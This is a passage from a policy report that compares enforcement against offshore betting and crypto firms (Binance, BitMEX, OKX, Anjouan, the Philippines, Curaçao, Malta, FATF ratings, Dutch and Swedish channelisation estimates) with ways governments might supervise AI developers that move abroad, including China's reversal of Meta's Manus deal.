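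*Binance Is Under Federal Investigation Over Iran Sanctions Again* (Daodu, 2026) reports that Binance was still under a court-ordered monitor in September 2026. By then prosecutors were investigating whether it had again failed to stop trades that broke sanctions on Iran. FintecDaily's *币安遭美国审查是否违反和解协议 或面临巨额罚款* (2026), summarising a Bloomberg report, says that the Justice Department was also reviewing whether Binance had kept to the 2023 settlement. Manhattan prosecutors had asked to seize $61 million that they believed came from black-market sales of Iranian oil and had passed through the exchange. They had not charged Binance or its staff, and Binance says it has a "zero-tolerance policy" on sanctions violations.

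It is too early to say whether the monitors failed, because it isn't publicly clear whether they missed these payments or helped uncover them. Politics may also affect the outcome. In June, Democratic senators led by Adam Schiff asked the Treasury and the Justice Department for updates on their oversight of Binance. The senators cited reports about Iran and about the company's ties to members of the Trump administration, according to Law360's *Dems Press Treasury, DOJ On Binance Sanctions Compliance*.

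A settlement that places a monitor inside an AI developer would suit AI oversight better than a fine, because the monitor could watch training runs and read test results. But it would work only while the government wanted to enforce it. Legislators could make it more secure by letting a court, rather than the president or a minister, decide when monitoring ends.

### BitMEX and OKX

BitMEX, an exchange for betting on crypto prices, opened in November 2014 through a company in the Seychelles. American prosecutors charged its three founders and an early employee on 1 October 2020, and police arrested one founder, Samuel Reed, in Massachusetts that day. The prosecutors alleged that another founder, Arthur Hayes, had boasted that bribing officials in the Seychelles cost only "a coconut". Hayes and the third founder, Ben Delo, surrendered to American authorities the following spring.

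The company agreed in August 2021 to pay up to $100 million to the CFTC and FinCEN. The founders pleaded guilty in early 2022, and none of them went to prison. The company pleaded guilty in July 2024, and a judge fined it another $100 million in January 2025. Two months later Trump pardoned the founders and also the company, though pardons for companies are very unusual.

OKX, whose staff helped Americans get past its own block, is another close comparison. FATF reports that OKX served Americans from 2017 and knew it had to register with FinCEN but chose not to. Customers could trade without proving who they were until November 2022, and could still trade through brokers who did not name them until early 2024. OKX pleaded guilty and agreed to pay more than $504 million.

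| Exchange | Opened | First public American case | Time open by then | Company's guilty plea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitMEX | November 2014 | October 2020 | Almost 6 years | July 2024 |
| Binance | July 2017 | March 2023 | 5 years 8 months | November 2023 |
| OKX | 2017 | February 2025 | More than 7 years | February 2025 |

The comparable delay for PokerStars, counted from UIGEA, was four and a half years. Three exchanges are a small sample, and they leave out companies the authorities never caught. But the delays are similar enough to suggest that a cross-border criminal case will usually come too late to stop a particular AI model.

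Some of this delay came from the way the law was written. Binance did not register within six months of opening, as required, but whether it had to register depended on how much business it did in the United States, which it was hiding. Prosecutors also needed its internal messages to show that it broke the law on purpose. An AI law could start with duties that are easier to check: registering, naming a responsible officer, and filing test results before launch. A regulator could prove within days that a developer had missed one of these, and ask a court for daily fines or a suspension while it investigated the rest.

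Such a law would give the regulator a formal violation to show banks, cloud companies and foreign governments early on, when they might still be able to help. The regulator would still have trouble collecting a fine from a company with no assets in the country.

### Antigua's case against the United States

A government that acts against foreign companies may have to defend itself. In 2003 Antigua complained to the WTO that American laws prevented Antiguan betting companies from serving Americans. In the 1990s the United States had promised to open its market for "other recreational services (except sporting)" to foreign companies. It said it had never meant to include gambling, but in April 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the promise covered gambling.

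The United States won a more important argument. WTO rules let a country break such a promise where this is necessary to protect public morals or public order, and the Appellate Body accepted that the American laws against remote gambling met this test. But a country using the exception may not discriminate unfairly, and a separate American law appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races. The United States could not show that foreign companies had the same right, so it lost because of this exemption rather than because it had restricted offshore gambling.

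In 2007 the United States began withdrawing its original promise rather than closing the exemption or opening it to foreigners. It offered other WTO members better access to different service markets in return. Antigua asked for permission to retaliate by $3.44 billion a year, while the United States argued for no more than $500,000. The WTO's arbitrator allowed $21 million a year. It assumed that the United States would have obeyed the ruling by opening only horse-race betting, which made its estimate of Antigua's loss much smaller.

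Antigua is a small island that depends on imports, so it could hardly hurt the United States with tariffs. The arbitrator therefore allowed it to stop protecting American copyrights, patents and trademarks up to the same value. WTO members gave final permission in January 2013. Ten years later Antigua had still not used the permission and had collected nothing, although the yearly amounts it was allowed added up to more than $300 million.

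For a government writing AI rules, the legal reasoning matters more than the money. A licence required of all developers, domestic and foreign, is much easier to defend than one required only of foreign developers. A government is most likely to go wrong with exemptions. If it tests foreign models strictly but lets a favoured domestic company launch first and file its results later, it repeats the mistake the United States made with horse racing. Many countries have made WTO commitments on computer services that may cover AI, although no WTO panel has settled this.

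The consequences would also depend on who complains. The United States could ignore Antigua, but a small country that discriminated against American developers would face a much more powerful opponent, which might not wait for a WTO ruling. The WTO's procedure has also become weaker, because the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses can block the result by appealing.

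### How China reversed the sale of Manus

The most direct test of whether an AI company can escape its home country's oversight involves Manus, an AI agent that browses the internet, writes reports and carries out other tasks for users. Butterfly Effect, the start-up behind it, began in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. It launched Manus in March 2025, then became a Singapore company that summer and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

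Manus does not seem to have left China to avoid a safety rule. In April 2025 Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, had led a $75 million investment that valued Manus at $500 million. An AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) says the company moved "amid US pressure". The US government had begun restricting American investment in Chinese AI in January 2025, so a Singapore address would have helped a company that wanted American money.

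Meta, the owner of Facebook, bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for about $2 billion. On 8 January China's commerce ministry said it and other departments would check whether the deal complied with rules on export controls, technology transfers and outbound investment. Meta said the purchase "complied fully with applicable law", according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). Chinese authorities barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China. On 27 April they blocked the purchase and ordered the companies to undo it.

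Separating the two businesses took about four months. By 11 June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems, and Manus's founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). A week later, early investors including HSG, ZhenFund and the Chinese technology company Tencent intended to buy Manus back for $2 billion, and Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (The Business Times, 2026).

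On 11 August Manus told some users that it would delete everything they had created with it since the day Meta bought it. They had until 23 August to save copies. Manus said only that it had to comply with "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world". In early September it announced that it was independent again under its founding team, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). It was still based in Singapore. Its final ownership had not been settled, and Tencent was under discussion as the largest shareholder, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026).

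Manus was independent again eight months after Meta bought it, far faster than any of the American crypto cases. China had several advantages. The authorities needed little secret evidence, because the companies responsible were publicly known and Meta had announced the deal itself. They could also put pressure on both sides. Two founders could not leave China, and Meta stood to lose advertisers there who provided about 11 percent of its 2024 revenue, even though China blocks its main services. Meta has not said that this revenue influenced its decision.

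### Two readings of the Manus case

The Manus case can be read as showing that AI companies can no longer escape their home country's control by relocating. Manus had a Singapore company, an American owner and no remaining need for its Chinese offices, and China still reversed the sale. On this view, a country can claim power over any AI company whose technology and founders came from there. The lawyers quoted in Caixin's digest give this some support. One thought that moving code to Singapore could itself trigger China's export rules, even though Manus had not built a large model of its own.

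The other reading is that the way Manus left made it easier to stop. It built its product in China and moved only after the product had become famous, which gave the authorities a legal link to the company. It then sold itself within about six months to one of America's largest technology companies, in an industry that both governments treat as a matter of national security. Two of its founders were in China when the authorities decided to act. A company that had done its early work abroad, kept its founders there and sold to a less prominent buyer would have been much harder to stop.

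The second reading fits the facts better, though one case can't settle the matter. China reversed the sale, but there is no sign that it tried to stop Manus from becoming a Singapore company in 2025, and Manus was still one after the separation. Relocating did not free the company or its founders from Chinese law. To test the first reading, we would need a case in which the founders also stayed out of China and the buyer had no business there.

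The case may also lead other founders, if they expect an exit ban, to leave before they have built anything valuable and not to come back for visits. China would then gain control over companies that have already left but lose some future ones earlier. A government that needs a judge's approval to stop someone from travelling could not easily copy the measure unless it had already charged the person with a crime.

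In one respect, Manus is a poor guide to how a frontier developer would fare, because it made an agent, did not train large models from scratch, and had no huge data centres to leave behind. If a frontier developer moved abroad, its origin country would probably have much more to seize or switch off.

### Power over Manus was not oversight of its safety

China's success with Manus shows how much power an origin country can keep, but it is not an example of safety oversight. The authorities were concerned with national security, technology exports and foreign investment. None of the published accounts describes an inspection of what Manus's agents could do, a demand for safety tests or any change to how the product behaves. China could make Manus change its owner without learning whether the agents were safe or making them safer.

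The new ownership could give Chinese officials more insight into Manus, particularly if it becomes a joint venture in China or Tencent takes a large stake, though that would depend on what the officials chose to ask.

A safety regulator in China's position could have approved the sale on condition that, whoever owned the service, inspectors could test new versions of the agents, see reports of serious incidents and suspend the service if necessary. The Binance settlement included this kind of continuing access, and the US government lifted its June 2026 order against Anthropic only after the company agreed to strengthen its safeguards. In both cases the government had something the company badly wanted and used it to change how the company operated.

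## Getting the new base country to keep up standards

A regulator in the base country can send inspectors into a developer's offices, demand records without going through another country's courts, and withdraw permission to operate, which foreign governments usually can't do. In crypto, FATF gives base countries primary responsibility for supervising the firms they host, including those firms' business abroad. But a country that has just attracted a new industry has little reason to annoy it. Some base countries for betting and crypto sold licences and hardly checked what the buyers did. Others became much stricter, usually because they had something more valuable to lose.

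### Anjouan's betting licences

Anjouan, an island in the Comoros off the east coast of Africa, licenses online betting companies for an initial fee of under €20,000. It charges them no tax on their winnings from customers, whereas Denmark would take 28 percent. A company can pay another €10,000 for a nominee shareholder and director, which keeps its real owners anonymous. These figures come from *Explosion in offshore licence providers is a key enabler of illegal betting* (2026), part of an investigation by Play the Game, a Danish organisation that reports on corruption in sport.

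The Comoros bans online gambling for its own residents, and licence-holders have to block them. The licence doesn't allow a company to serve residents of other countries either. In June 2026, Anjouan's regulator denied that its licence was "a universal authorisation to operate in every country in the world", according to SBC News (2026).

Companies buy the licence anyway because it makes them look respectable. Customers may think someone has checked the company. Banks and payment companies, which must check their clients under anti-money-laundering law, can cite the licence if something later goes wrong. A government that asks banks or cloud companies to refuse "unlicensed" AI developers should therefore say which countries' licences count.

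The business has grown quickly. *Mapping the Offshore Gambling Regulators* (2025), a University of Bristol study by Marko Begovic and Steve Menary, identified 20 jurisdictions that sold such licences and 825 active licences in Anjouan, according to Inside World Football's *Anjouan provides go-to haven for world’s regulation-adverse online bookies*. By February 2026 Anjouan had more than 1,300 licence-holders, according to Play the Game. Its reporters looked up some of these companies at random and found no trace of most. The few they could trace were shell companies in secretive jurisdictions, and the reporters could not identify any real owners.

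There is less evidence about how customers fared. According to the website Affroom, the Bristol study reported that complaints about Anjouan's licence-holders rose 90 percent in 2024, with customers citing delayed payments, blocked accounts and failures to exclude people who had asked to be barred. But the number of licence-holders was probably rising fast too, so complaints per company may have risen much less, or not at all.

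Anjouan's regulator says it screens applicants against sanctions lists, reviews their finances and turns some away (Focus Gaming News' *Anjouan gambling regulator responds to global criticism of licensing regime*). In January 2026 it published a stricter summary of licence-holders' duties. But Play the Game's industry sources had seen no sign of enforcement by April, and a regulator with a handful of staff could hardly audit more than a thousand companies.

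Private licensing bodies run by foreigners keep a larger share of the money than Anjouan's government does (Play the Game, *The great enabler of Anjouan’s offshore licensing system*, 2026). This suggests that a group of rich countries could pay the Comoros fairly little to close the business. But the central figure, Ron Mendelson, a Canadian who works from Costa Rica, is already promoting Nevis, in the Caribbean, as another destination, so those countries might soon have to pay another government.

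### Fake trading on crypto exchanges

Anjouan's record doesn't show how licensed companies behave compared with unlicensed ones. *Crypto Wash Trading* (Cong, Li and colleagues, 2023) makes this comparison for crypto exchanges by looking for wash trades, in which the same person is both buyer and seller and the only purpose is to make the exchange look busy. Exchanges had a strong incentive to fake trades because websites ranked them by trading volume. An exchange that faked 70 percent of its reported volume rose by about 46 places.

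The study covers 448 million trades in four cryptocurrencies on 29 exchanges, from July to early November 2019. Cong and colleagues counted three exchanges as regulated because they had New York State's crypto licence: Coinbase, Gemini and Bitstamp. They divided the other 26 into ten with a lot of web traffic and 16 smaller ones, and applied three tests:

- **First digits.** In many kinds of natural data, the chance that a number begins with the digit *d* is log<sub>10</sub>(1 + 1/*d*), which is 30.1 percent for 1 and only 4.6 percent for 9. All three regulated exchanges fitted this pattern. A fifth of the larger unregulated exchanges and half of the smaller ones failed to fit it for at least one currency.
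- **Round sizes.** People like to trade round amounts such as half a bitcoin, while a program that makes fake trades tends to choose sizes at random. Trades clustered at round sizes on all the regulated exchanges, but half of the smaller unregulated ones showed no clustering at all.
- **Very large trades.** In ordinary markets, large trades become rarer at a predictable rate as their size increases. The study checks whether each exchange's largest trades follow that rule.

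Cong and colleagues then used round sizes to estimate how much volume was fake. They calculated *r*, the ratio of unrounded to round trading on the regulated exchanges, and treated any unrounded trading above that ratio as fake:

fake volume = unrounded volume − (*r* × round volume)

Suppose *r* is 3, and an unregulated exchange reports $10 million of round trades and $90 million of unrounded ones. We would expect $30 million of unrounded trades, so the other $60 million, or 60 percent of the total, counts as fake. The actual average for the 26 unregulated exchanges was 77.5 percent, and the median was 79.1 percent.

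The estimate depends on the three regulated exchanges being honest and having customers similar to those of the other exchanges. An exchange with many honest customers who trade by computer could look worse than it was. But the first-digit test doesn't depend on this comparison, and it also found problems only on unregulated exchanges.

It is harder to tell whether regulation caused the difference. The regulated exchanges had all existed for at least five years, and Cong and colleagues found that older exchanges with more users faked less. Honest exchanges are probably also more willing to apply for a demanding licence. Some of the "unregulated" exchanges had a licence elsewhere. One was Liquid, whose Japanese operator later became FTX Japan, and its trades clustered at round sizes much as Coinbase's did. The study is good evidence that companies with a strict licence tend to be honest, but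 weaker evidence that the licence is the reason.

Outsiders could do this research because exchanges publish the time, price and size of every trade. AI developers publish nothing comparable about the models they use internally. If a developer's base country doesn't inspect those models, researchers abroad will have little data for checking whether the developer is lying about them.

### How the Philippines turned against offshore betting

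Unlike Anjouan, the Philippines attracted gambling companies that had offices and staff there. From the mid-2010s it licensed companies to serve gamblers abroad, mostly in China. Play the Game reports that as many as 150,000 Chinese workers came to Manila's business districts to staff these companies, known as POGOs. Criminals enslaved and tortured some of these workers, and murdered others. Investigators also linked the industry to financial scams, money laundering and kidnapping, according to Inside World Football.

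China publicly urged the Philippines to ban online gambling in 2019, but the Philippines kept licensing it for another five years. In November 2024 President Ferdinand Marcos outlawed the industry by decree and revoked its licences, and most of the companies have since gone. The timing suggests that the crimes committed in the Philippines mattered more to its government than the losses of gamblers in China. Concern for its banks may also have contributed, because the country was trying to get off FATF's list of countries with weak controls on money laundering. It was removed from the list in February 2025.

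A country that hosts an AI developer is less likely to change its mind in this way. The developer would bring construction jobs, tax revenue and heavy demand for electricity. If criminals misused the developer's models or stole the weights, most of the victims would probably live elsewhere. The host might have no domestic reason to become stricter until after a serious accident.

### What made the Isle of Man and Curaçao stricter

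The Isle of Man, between Britain and Ireland, had its banks to protect as well as its betting industry. After a group of Chinese criminals abused its licensing system in the King Gaming scandal, the island feared a bad assessment from MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe body that checks countries' defences against money laundering. This could have badly damaged the banks, which are central to the island's economy. Police raided companies, the regulator revoked several licences, and other dubious operators left before it could act against them.

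Curaçao, where four companies had been selling sub-licences with very little official supervision, changed for a different reason. It is an autonomous part of the Kingdom of the Netherlands, and the Dutch government made gambling reform one of its conditions for financial support during the Covid pandemic. Scandals involving local officials added to the pressure. In December 2024 Curaçao passed a law, the LOK, that abolished the sub-licences and required operators to get a licence directly from the regulator.

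Many operators left Curaçao for Anjouan at first. Play the Game reports that by April 2026 the departures seemed to have stopped and some companies were coming back, but it gives no numbers or explanation. Companies may be returning because a licence becomes more useful once banks start to trust it. Mendelson says "Curaçao is finished", but he earns money when companies choose Anjouan instead.

Other governments could put pressure on the Isle of Man because it needed foreign banks to trust it, and on Curaçao because it needed Dutch money. The Comoros is harder to put pressure on because it has no large banking industry to protect and most of the licence revenue goes to foreigners. A government that wants a base country to supervise an AI developer should find out what that country wants from abroad, and ask for the supervision while it can still withhold what the country wants.

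### Singapore's rule for crypto firms with only foreign customers

Until 30 June 2025, a crypto firm could operate from Singapore without a licence if all its customers were in other countries. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, then began requiring these firms to have a licence and warned that it would "generally not issue" one (MAS, *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Clarifies Regulatory Regime For Digital Token Service Providers*, 2025).

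MAS said that such firms carry a higher risk of money laundering, and that it can't supervise them effectively if their real activity is abroad (Singapore Law Watch's *MAS clarifies position on regulation of digital token service providers*). Firms already licensed to serve people in Singapore could still take foreign customers. The new rule therefore targeted firms that wanted to benefit from Singapore's reputation while avoiding its regulator.

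Parliament had passed the underlying law in 2022, but MAS confirmed the details only a month before the deadline, and firms hurried to move staff abroad. MAS said the rule affected "a very small number" of firms. Industry sources quoted in a Straits Times report, reproduced by Singapore Law Watch, thought more than 500 employees would probably move to the United Arab Emirates or Hong Kong. Both could be right if a few large firms employed most of these people.

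Singapore protected its reputation, but it did not put the departing firms under better supervision. Bybit, one of the world's largest exchanges, was among those reportedly considering leaving. A year later, MAS added it to a list that warns investors about unlicensed firms (Hamzah, 2026, *MAS adds one of world’s largest crypto exchanges to list warning investors*). Bybit said it had been restricting access for users in Singapore.

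Singapore was still admitting other technology companies, including Manus, which moved there the same summer. Its reason for refusing crypto licences would apply to any AI developer that the host country could not inspect. A developer that trained its models in the host country would be easier to supervise than these crypto firms in one respect, because its main activity would take place there. The host would still need specialists who understood what they were inspecting. If it had none, it could refuse permission for the data centre, as MAS refused licences.

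### FATF's ratings and lists

FATF sends assessors from other governments to read a country's laws, interview its officials and rate it against 40 recommendations, one of which covers crypto. They also judge how well the country's system works in practice, using 11 expected outcomes. FATF cannot fine a country or close an exchange, but it may put a country with serious weaknesses on its "grey list" until the country has completed an agreed plan. The worst cases go on the "black list", and FATF asks other countries to take extra precautions against them.

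Banks do most of the enforcing. They check payments to and from a listed country more carefully, or stop handling them, which makes trade and borrowing more expensive for everyone there. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimated in 2021 that flows of foreign capital into a country fell by an average of 7.6 percent of its annual output when FATF put it on the grey list.

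FATF extended its standards to crypto in 2018 and 2019. The ratings since then, from the July update by FATF (2026), show how slowly countries have followed:

| Year | Jurisdictions assessed | Largely compliant | Partially compliant | Not compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 53 | 23% | 62% | 15% |
| 2023 | 98 | 25% | 51% | 24% |
| 2024 | 130 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| April 2025 | 138 | 29% | 49% | 21% |
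| April 2026 | 149 | 34% | 43% | 22% |

Only one jurisdiction was fully compliant in any year since 2023. The share that was not compliant has risen since 2022, but FATF also assessed many more jurisdictions each year, so the rise doesn't mean that countries got worse. Jurisdictions with less money and expertise have had the most difficulty complying.

Between April 2025 and April 2026, the number of largely compliant jurisdictions rose from 40 to 51, which is real progress for a single year, though the number that were not compliant also rose, from 29 to 33. Almost seven years after FATF adopted the detailed standards, nearly two-thirds of the jurisdictions it had assessed still fell short of "largely compliant".

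Passing laws has also been easier than enforcing them. In FATF's 2026 survey, 91 jurisdictions had passed its "travel rule", which requires crypto firms to send the payer's and recipient's details with a transfer, but 55 of them had not yet taken any action to enforce it. Only 59 of the 149 assessed jurisdictions had a satisfactory licensing requirement. The survey relies on governments' own reports, and some said they had inspected crypto firms although they had never licensed any.

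An AI standard would need to reach fewer countries than FATF's. FATF notes that the jurisdictions it considers important account for about 97 percent of the crypto market, and frontier training is probably more concentrated still. Assessors might have to visit only a dozen countries, but they would have to return far more often than FATF does. A country's inspections could fall behind within a year if its developer released several new generations of models in that time.

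### Malta and the EU's shared rules

Malta's case shows that pressure from abroad can get a country to fix the problems that assessors check for without making it stricter elsewhere. In June 2021 Malta became the first EU member on FATF's grey list, mainly because of concerns about hidden company ownership and tax evasion. It dealt with these well enough to leave the list a year later.

In June 2023, a year after leaving the list, Malta passed a law to protect its gambling companies from foreign courts. Courts in Austria and Germany had been ordering Maltese-licensed companies to repay customers' losses because the companies had no licence in the customers' countries. The law required Maltese courts to refuse to enforce such judgments if the company had acted lawfully under its Maltese licence. A customer who won in an Austrian court could therefore be unable to collect from a company whose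 assets were in Malta.

EU countries must normally enforce one another's civil judgments, but they can refuse on public policy grounds. Malta argued that the law only wrote down its existing public policy. The European Commission disagreed and opened formal proceedings against Malta in June 2025, two years after the law passed. A base country may protect an important industry for years, even when it shares courts and a market with the countries where the industry's customers live.

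Crypto licences raised a similar problem, even though the rules were supposed to be the same everywhere. Under the EU's crypto regulation, MiCA, a firm licensed by one member state can serve customers throughout the European Economic Area, which also includes Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The Singapore-founded firm Paymonade got such a licence in 2026 (Chakraborty, 2026, *Singapore-founded Paymonade secures licence to offer crypto-asset services across EEA*). A firm therefore has a reason to apply wherever it expects the quickest or easiest approval.

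Malta was one of the fastest countries to issue these licences. In January 2025 OKX announced it had one, about a month before it pleaded guilty in the United States. In July 2025 the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA, published a review of how Malta had licensed an unnamed crypto firm. ESMA found that the Maltese regulator had enough skilled staff, but had approved the firm before resolving some important problems. Regulators in France, Italy and Austria then called for ESMA to supervise the largest firms directly, and France's regulator said it might try to block firms licensed elsewhere in the EU.

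ESMA examined only one approval, so its review can't show how often Malta was too lenient. But the case suggests that a common rulebook needs a common supervisor, or at least a body that checks the national supervisors. The EU's AI Act avoids much of this problem for general-purpose models because the Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for them itself, so a developer that moved from Paris to Malta would still answer to the same supervisor.

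### A proposal to certify countries

The most detailed plan for applying FATF's approach to AI comes from Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. The system would work in four steps:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for developing and selling powerful AI.
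2. Each country puts the standards into its own law and sets up a regulator to enforce them.
3. The organisation checks both the law and the regulator, and certifies the country if they are good enough.
4. Certified countries refuse to buy AI products from uncertified countries, or to sell them advanced chips and other things needed to build AI.

One version of the standards would require three kinds of licence. A developer would need one to operate and another for each model trained with more than, say, 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need one, and would have to turn away unlicensed developers. This last rule would help when a developer moves abroad, because the developer would need a licensed data centre in any certified country it chose.

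The plan gives a base country a reason to be strict even if it cares little about AI safety. Without a certificate, its developers would lose foreign customers and it would have trouble importing chips. Anjouan's betting regulator has no such reason, because its licence-holders can serve foreign customers even if those customers' countries don't approve of Anjouan.

Trager and colleagues would also require countries to impose the trade restrictions in order to be certified. Countries often hope that others will punish a rule-breaker so that they don't have to. Under this rule, a country that went on trading freely with an uncertified one would risk its own certificate. There is a precedent in aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries' regulators meet international safety standards and can keep a country's airlines out if its regulator doesn't.

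A small country could ask the organisation to inspect its developers, which would help host countries that have electricity but few AI specialists. Countries with leading developers would probably refuse, because foreign inspectors might learn how to build the same models. They would inspect their own developers, and the organisation would assess only whether their inspection system was adequate. Leading developers would therefore be less likely than others to be inspected independently, even though they need it most.

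The import ban would also be hard to apply as written. It covers goods "whose supply chains embody AI" from uncertified countries, which could include a car whose manufacturer used a foreign AI model to write some of its software. A customs officer couldn't detect this by looking at the car. The ban would be more practical if it covered only AI services sold directly to people and businesses. It would then resemble activity-based licensing, with an added condition about the developer's base country.

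### What governments have built since 2023

Trager and colleagues hoped countries would settle the organisation's structure within six months of a global summit. The summit took place in Britain in November 2023, but governments have not created the organisation. They have set up a network of national AI safety institutes that compare testing methods, and a United Nations scientific panel on AI. Technical standards bodies have also continued their work, as *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes. None of these can certify a country or restrict its trade.

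Governments don't yet agree on which models a certificate would cover. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all of the twenty dealt with the same subjects in similar terms, but in very different kinds of law. Of the seventeen that defined the models they meant to cover, only the EU and South Korea combined a property of the model itself with a numerical threshold. The other fifteen relied on a written description or on the kind of content a model produces. An assessor could check fairly easily whether a country had licensed every model above a set amount of computing, but would have to argue about whether a model fitted a description.

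Certification could also become a way to keep competitors out. *Position* (2026) warns that large companies can take over the writing of technical standards, or make compliance too expensive for smaller ones. Poor countries might then see the certificate as a trade barrier and refuse to cooperate. The proposed organisation could reduce this risk by giving these countries seats on its board and free help with inspections.

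### Base countries that are rich, armed or racing

A small, poor country would find it hard to host a frontier developer if the countries that make chips objected. The plan is harder to carry out when the host can pay for what it needs, defend itself, or build its own frontier AI.

The United Arab Emirates has responded to outside pressure before. FATF put it on the grey list in March 2022 and removed it in February 2024, after it had strengthened its controls on money laundering. Despite its wealth, the government had a good reason to cooperate because it wanted the country to be an international financial centre. The country also needs American chips, which puts the United States in a strong position to demand inspections. But a rich host can offer investment, energy and diplomatic support in return for easier terms.

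Armed countries have been harder to influence. North Korea has been on FATF's black list for years, and in 2026 FATF still counts its cryptocurrency thefts among the main dangers. A government that has already lost most of its foreign trade has little left to lose from a bad rating. Large countries may avoid a bad rating. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine, but had still not blacklisted it by late 2025, despite repeated Ukrainian requests. FATF's members decide by consensus, so a few governments can protect a country they trade with.

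A base country would be hardest to persuade if it were itself racing to build the most powerful AI. It might welcome a developer because the developer expects to move faster by avoiding safety rules. It might accept losing some export revenue to gain an advantage over its rivals. It would also be reluctant to let anyone inspect work it regarded as vital to national security.

The United States and China are the countries most likely to be in this position, and certification would need both of them. The United States controls most of the chips that certified countries would withhold from others. China has a large market and its own chip industry, so it could support a developer that most other countries refused to deal with. Trager and colleagues recognise that rival powers have conflicting interests here, and that if one important country left, others could abandon the stricter version of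 the agreement.

If the United States became the lenient base country, other governments could not realistically cut it off from chips. They could still bar its developers from selling to their residents unless the developers accepted inspections, as the EU could under the AI Act. That would work best if the EU, Britain, Japan and India asked for the same information together, because a developer might give up one of these markets but would find it much more expensive to give up all four.

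## Deciding how strict to be and measuring what slips away

Governments that agree to act together still have to decide how much to demand of developers. A stricter rule does more good among the developers who stay under it, but it may also cause more developers to leave. Leakage is the share of an activity, or of its risk, that moves out of a rule's reach.

Gambling regulators constantly face this trade-off, because the people who most need a rule are often the ones it inconveniences most. A monthly deposit limit makes no difference to someone who bets €20 a week, but it stops someone who would otherwise lose €2,000 a month, and that person can look for an unlicensed site with no limit.

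To find out whether this is happening, regulators estimate the channelisation rate, the share of a country's gambling done with licensed operators. If the rate falls, a regulator can loosen its rules, take stronger action against unlicensed operators, or accept the loss because the rules help the customers who remain. The rate doesn't measure harm, though, and a government could raise it by letting licensed operators do everything unlicensed ones do.

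### The latest channelisation rates

Few gambling regulators regularly publish the share of gambling that goes to licensed operators, according to *Kanaliseringsgrad på den svenska spelmarknaden 2025* (2026), the Swedish regulator Spelinspektionen's account of its own measurements. The newest Dutch figure for share of revenue is from Evans (2026), *Dutch regulated gambling captures just 59% of market revenue*. The Danish figure comes from BOS, a Swedish trade association for online gambling, as reported in Focus Gaming News' *Swedish report hails drop in problem gambling rates*.

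| Country and period | Figure | What it counts | Who produced it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, second half of 2025 | 91% or 95% licensed | Players | The regulator, from tracking software on the devices of a consumer panel |
| Netherlands, 2025 | About 59% licensed | Money | The regulator, whose money estimates have relied on Google searches |
| Sweden, 2025 | 84% licensed | Stakes and website visits | The regulator, from a survey and web traffic |
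| Denmark | 91% licensed | Unclear | Quoted by BOS |
| Britain, 2026 | 1% use illegal sites | People | The regulator, from a survey |

These figures can't be ranked against each other. The British one is not a channelisation rate, and converting it into one would require knowing how many people gamble and how much each group spends. The Danish regulator's 91 percent could come from its published survey of players or from estimates it has used by H2 Gambling Capital, a British research company.

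### Why counts of players and of money differ

The Dutch regulator estimates both, and gets very different answers. For its estimate of players, it buys data from the research firm GfK, whose software records every site that about 6,000 people visit on their computers and phones. Anyone who opens a page that only a customer would see, such as an account profile, counts as a player.

In an average month in the second half of 2025, about 480,000 people used only licensed sites, 30,000 used only illegal ones and 20,000 used both, according to Kansspelautoriteit's *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen Voorjaar 2026* (2026). The licensed share is 91 or 95 percent, depending on how one counts people who used both. The panel contains only about 300 players. If the proportions in it are the same, everything it shows about illegal gambling comes from roughly 30 people.

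Even a perfect count of players would give a poor idea of where the money goes, because a few people gamble far more than the rest. If *p* is the share of players who use licensed sites, and each of the others spends *k* times as much as they do, then:

licensed share of money = *p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *k*)

If 6 percent of players use unlicensed sites and each spends 15 times as much as a player on licensed sites, licensed sites have 94 percent of the players but only about 51 percent of the money (0.94 ÷ 1.84). The Dutch regulator's first figures for early 2025 were similar, at about 94 percent of players and 49 percent of money, according to SBC News (2026).

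The regulator can count licensed operators' revenue directly, but it has to estimate what illegal sites earn. It does this by combining Google search counts for each gambling site with data from licensed operators and known illegal ones. In 2024 and 2025, the search data suggested that illegal revenue had quadrupled within a few months and then halved. The regulator traced the swings to three operators, which it suspected of manipulating their search numbers, and excluded them from its estimate. It then estimated that licensed sites took 53 percent of the revenue in the second half of 2025.

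The two Dutch estimates are hard to reconcile. Licensed sites took about €100 million a month in that half-year, so their 53 percent share implies about €89 million for illegal sites. That is nearly €1,800 a month for each of the 50,000 people who used illegal sites, compared with about €200 for each person using licensed ones. This is a very high average, although some gamblers do lose that much. People who gamble illegally may be reluctant to install tracking software, in which case the panel misses many of them. The search method may also overstate what illegal sites earn.

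The money estimates have also changed a lot after publication. In October 2025 Dutch News' *Illegal online gambling grows, outstrips licenced websites* reported that Dutch players had spent more on illegal sites than on legal ones in the first half of that year. By April 2026 the regulator put the licensed share for the same six months at 56 percent. In October 2026 it gave about 59 percent for the whole of 2025. That is higher than its earlier figures for either half of the year, 56 and 53 percent, so it must have revised its estimates again. The government's letter to parliament that month, in 1848.nl's *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen najaar 2026 en Deelname aan kansspelen in Caribisch Nederland* (2026), nevertheless described the general picture as unchanged.

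### How Sweden arrives at 84 percent

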